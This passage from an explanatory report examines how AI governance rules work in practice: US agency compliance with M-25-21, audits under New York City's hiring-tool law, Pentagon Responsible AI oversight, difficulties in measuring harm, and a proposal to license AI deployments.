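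The deadline led agencies to withdraw some systems. Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses back to an earlier stage or retired them, and the Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the requirements.

Reclassification is harder to judge. The Department of Energy decided that two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory were no longer high-impact. This may well be correct, because staff seldom base a decision about someone's rights on a general office assistant. But reclassifying a tool also frees the department from the duties that apply to high-impact tools, and takes much less work than meeting them. The department's waiver is odd. It excused a document search tool at Los Alamos from independent review, but the inventory listed the tool as not high-impact, so the review was not compulsory.

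The silent agencies include some whose uses of AI are among the most sensitive. Homeland Security's Mobile Fortify app lets officers photograph people and check their identity against a biometric database. The department had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this did not excuse missing a legal obligation. Agencies had also been preparing for similar practices for about two years, since the Biden administration's memorandum of March 2024.

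### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to private employers since July 2023, which makes it one of the few AI rules with a record long enough to study. An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must get an independent audit of the tool every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The auditor compares groups by sex and by race or ethnicity. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with it, though other discrimination laws apply.

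About five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). They found 18 audit reports (about 5% of the sample) and 13 notices to candidates (about 3%).

These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies if a bank weighs an automated score at 40% and two interviews at 30% each, but not if it uses the same software and weighs the score at 30% and the interviews at 35% each. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge that decision.

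An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might consider its tool exempt, might be waiting for an auditor, or might have hidden a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell whether the employer is complying. If only 20 of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, the 18 published audits would mean 90% compliance. If 300 used one, compliance would be 6%.

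Employers also have a reason to avoid an audit. Publishing one might supply evidence for a discrimination case, which could cost much more than the maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Companies that expect good results are therefore more likely to publish, which may partly explain why nearly all the ratios Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8.

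### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection, and its results are less favourable. It includes every audit the researchers could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 from 44 reports. Just over half of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law bars employers from using a tool whose last audit is more than a year old.

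Many of the ratios are also less certain than they look. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants and left them out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and another *x* applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies between

s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x).

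Suppose 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men advance, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. Suppose also that the sex of another 20 applicants is unknown. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would fall to 37.5% (45 of 120) and their ratio to 0.75. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones in background, 28% would be.

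Some audits barely tested the tool. The law allows artificial test data when an employer has too little real data, and one auditor used a program that generated applicants' scores at random. Such an audit compares random scores for men and women instead of scores from the tool, but the employer can still publish it as a bias audit.

### Enforcement in New York

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff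 found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

The comptroller's finding also makes the small number of complaints weaker evidence that applicants were content. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published, but applicants often did not know that a tool had scored them, and a call about it would probably have gone to the wrong office.

The department accepted most of the recommendations and promised better routing of complaints, staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It now has a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department also has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decisions among its priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their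 automated hiring tools before the department asks.

More staff should help the department find faulty audits, but will help less with employers that adjust their weights to stay outside the law, because that may be legal. Illinois, by contrast, prohibits the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions as well as requiring notice, under amendments in force since January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An employer there therefore cannot satisfy the law just by publishing a bad result.

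### Responsible AI in the Defense Department

M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems, so much military AI falls under the Defense Department's own policy, Responsible AI. The policy is based on ethical principles from 2020 and a 2022 plan with 64 lines of effort. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the department has carried out the policy.

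The congressional auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, about one use of AI each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), nine had set up an oversight body in their guidance or begun to. The answers about the individual systems were less reassuring:

| Question about the selected system | Answers from ten respondents |
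|---|---|
| Do any of its requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six yes, four no |
| Will someone continuously monitor its output after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |

An oversight body described in guidance may never have examined the system in question. GAO cautions that ten cases cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. The answers may also be too favourable because they come from the offices responsible for the systems.

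The Pentagon's central organisation for Responsible AI was also weak. Its coordinating council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets. Officials in four parts of the department said collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 lines of effort from the 2022 plan were unfinished.

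Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) relays two survey responses that point to practical obstacles besides staffing. The Marine Corps said the Responsible AI tools were unavailable in its classified environment, and the Air Force said it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models.

GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing, and the department agreed to both. However, officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. The department's priorities have also changed. Its January 2026 strategy calls for an "AI first" force and describes Responsible AI as using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. A supplier's restriction on military use of its model could therefore count as an obstacle to Responsible AI, even if the supplier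 meant it as a safeguard.

### Why harm is hard to measure

None of these records shows whether compliance reduces harm. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot know whether Local Law 144 has made hiring discrimination better or worse, because too few employers publish bias audits and nobody knows which employers the law covers.

Counting incidents does not solve the problem. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things, which amount to

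reported incidents = uses × harm per use × share of harms that people report.

In the loan example, the bank wrongly refuses 2% of 40,000 applications, which harms 800 applicants. If 5% of those 800 complain, the bank receives 40 complaints. Suppose the bank then adopts a framework that cuts wrong refusals to 1.5% and makes complaining easier, so that 10% of those wrongly refused complain. Wrong refusals fall by a quarter, to 600, while complaints rise by half, to 60. If a bank abandoned its complaints service, complaints would fall while harm rose, and the bank would look safer.

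Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating trends in harm and in use separately, and stating how much confidence the data allow. Their scheme includes the label "unclassifiable", which is likely to be common until companies disclose how often they use their systems.

A convincing study would compare similar organisations with and without a framework, and measure errors the same way in both groups. Careful organisations are more likely to adopt frameworks, so a simple comparison would mix the framework's effects with those of their caution. The EU AI Act will allow a partial comparison after December 2027, because many systems already on the market will be exempt and new ones will not. But the exempt systems will also be older, and older models may make more mistakes regardless of the law. Researchers could make a better comparison if a regulator introduced inspections in a random order, because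 the inspected and uninspected organisations would then be similar on average.

### A study of 480 incidents

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) address this question more directly than the records above. They checked 480 incidents from a public database covering 2020 to 2026 for evidence of the monitoring, reporting and other steps that the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and EU data protection law call for. In 77.1% of the incidents, they found no evidence of the monitoring described in Article 72 of the AI Act. Organisations withdrew or suspended the system in 57.5% of the incidents, but usually after the harm and under outside pressure.

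Internal monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Of those 24, 87.5% showed full or partial compliance with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders found.

Much of that gap comes from the method. Software searched the incident reports for keywords, and one sign of compliance with Article 72 was how the organisation had detected the incident. An incident found through internal monitoring therefore counted as evidence of monitoring almost by definition. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including the small number of internal cases and the likelihood that companies quietly fix many problems that never reach the database.

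The Act's high-risk duties had also not taken effect when these incidents happened, so the study measures how far organisations were already doing what the Act will require. Most of the reports came from public sources, and journalists describing a faulty system rarely mention whether the company wrote an impact assessment. The finding that 99.6% of incidents lacked evidence of a data protection assessment therefore probably reflects what gets reported more than what companies did. Because the database contains only failures, the study cannot show how many failures monitoring prevented.

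### Evidence from other fields

Research on computer security, surgery and workplace safety gives some idea of what to expect from AI risk frameworks. The UK government says that organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its basic security certification scheme, make 92% fewer insurance claims. Some of that difference must come from the kind of organisation that seeks a certificate. The scheme also requires specific technical measures that block attacks directly, such as firewalls and prompt updates, so the figure is better evidence for payment limits and access controls than for impact assessments.

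Surgical checklists are a closer match for an AI framework, because they are procedures that people can follow well or badly. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that introduced one. Ontario later made checklists compulsory. Urbach and colleagues found in 2014 that the death rate across 101 hospitals there had gone from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. The hospitals had reported using the checklist almost every time. The first study had no comparison group, so it may have overstated the benefit. But Ontario's result would also occur if surgeons ticked the boxes without having the conversation the checklist is meant to prompt. Organisations could easily complete AI impact assessments in the same superficial way.

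Outside inspection has better evidence behind it. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had inspected at random with 409 similar ones that it had not. They found that injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected sites, and they found no loss of jobs. The random selection makes this stronger evidence than any before-and-after comparison, and the result supports checking what organisations do instead of relying on what they report. Inspections of AI might achieve less, because a biased credit score is harder to spot than a missing guard on a saw.

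### What compliance costs

Reliable cost figures are scarce, and the best-known ones are forecasts. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. It estimated that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, and that human oversight would cost the deployer €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

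The estimate for oversight looks low for the bank. Two loan officers at an illustrative €60,000 each cost €120,000 a year, 15 times the Commission's upper figure of €8,000. Some of that is not a compliance cost, since the bank would need people to handle difficult applications anyway. But a company that budgeted €8,000 to review 40,000 decisions would pay 20 cents for each, enough for only a few seconds of review.

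No one can show whether a rule is worth the money without measuring its costs and benefits. Regulators could measure both cheaply by asking a sample of companies to record staff hours and error rates for a year before and after the rule takes effect.

### Licences instead of documents

Some critics think better enforcement of the current frameworks would not solve the main problem. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, argues that the frameworks produce descriptions, reports and plans, but no decision on whether a particular system may run in a particular place. A bank can follow the NIST framework completely and still not know whether its loan agent is safe enough. By contrast, an aircraft needs a certificate of airworthiness before it carries passengers.

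Saparning proposes a licence for each deployment. An assessor would score the system from 0 to 100 on five dimensions: risk, alignment (how well it follows human goals and rules), externality (its effects on third parties), control and auditability. The system would have to reach the regulator's threshold on every dimension. Suppose the loan agent scores 85, 80, 78, 90 and 60, and each threshold is 70. Its average is 78.6, but it would not get a licence because its auditability score is below 70. Separate thresholds avoid the weakness in Canada's questionnaire, where points for consultation can make up for a missing safeguard.

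For the most dangerous uses, the lower end of each score's margin of error must also reach the threshold, so a score of 72 give or take 5 would fail. An approved system would get a digitally signed certificate with an expiry date. The authority could suspend the certificate after an incident or a change to the model, and insurers and customers could check it automatically.

Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, yet its formula approves a system only if every score is high enough. Taken literally, this means a more dangerous system would pass the risk test more easily, so the scale is presumably meant to run the other way. More importantly, someone still has to decide what a control score of 70 means and which tests would establish it. The digital signature can prove only that nobody altered the score, so it would not reveal an assessor's mistake.

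Saparning also overstates the gap. Under M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI if they cannot properly mitigate its risks, and some agencies withdrew systems around the April deadline. An agency judges its own system under the memorandum, and the EU Act lets providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own products. A licence would differ by giving that decision to somebody outside the agency or provider.

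Defenders of frameworks reply first that safeguards should be proportionate. M-25-21 directs agencies to match their practices to the expected risk, whereas requiring a licence for every deployment could delay harmless deployments and improvements to existing systems. If the provider updated the language model every month and each new licence took six weeks, the bank would always be running an old version. A regulator could limit these delays by requiring licences only for systems that act without human approval, or by allowing minor updates under an existing licence.

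They also expect organisations to learn from using flexible frameworks, but that requires someone to record what happened. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* recommended in 2026 that four large agencies, including the Defense Department and Veterans Affairs, require staff to collect lessons systematically from their AI purchases. All four agreed. Until they put this requirement in place, one agency can repeat a mistake that another has already made.

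The defenders' best argument is that documents make enforcement possible. The comptroller's staff could find 17 potential problems in New York only because the law had made employers publish their audits. FedScoop could see that NASA's inventory contradicted the agency's statement because NASA had to keep a public inventory. A licensing authority would need the same kind of evidence and staff who could read it. If it examined applications the way the New York department examined those 32 companies, it would license most of the faulty systems, and their owners could then point to their licences.
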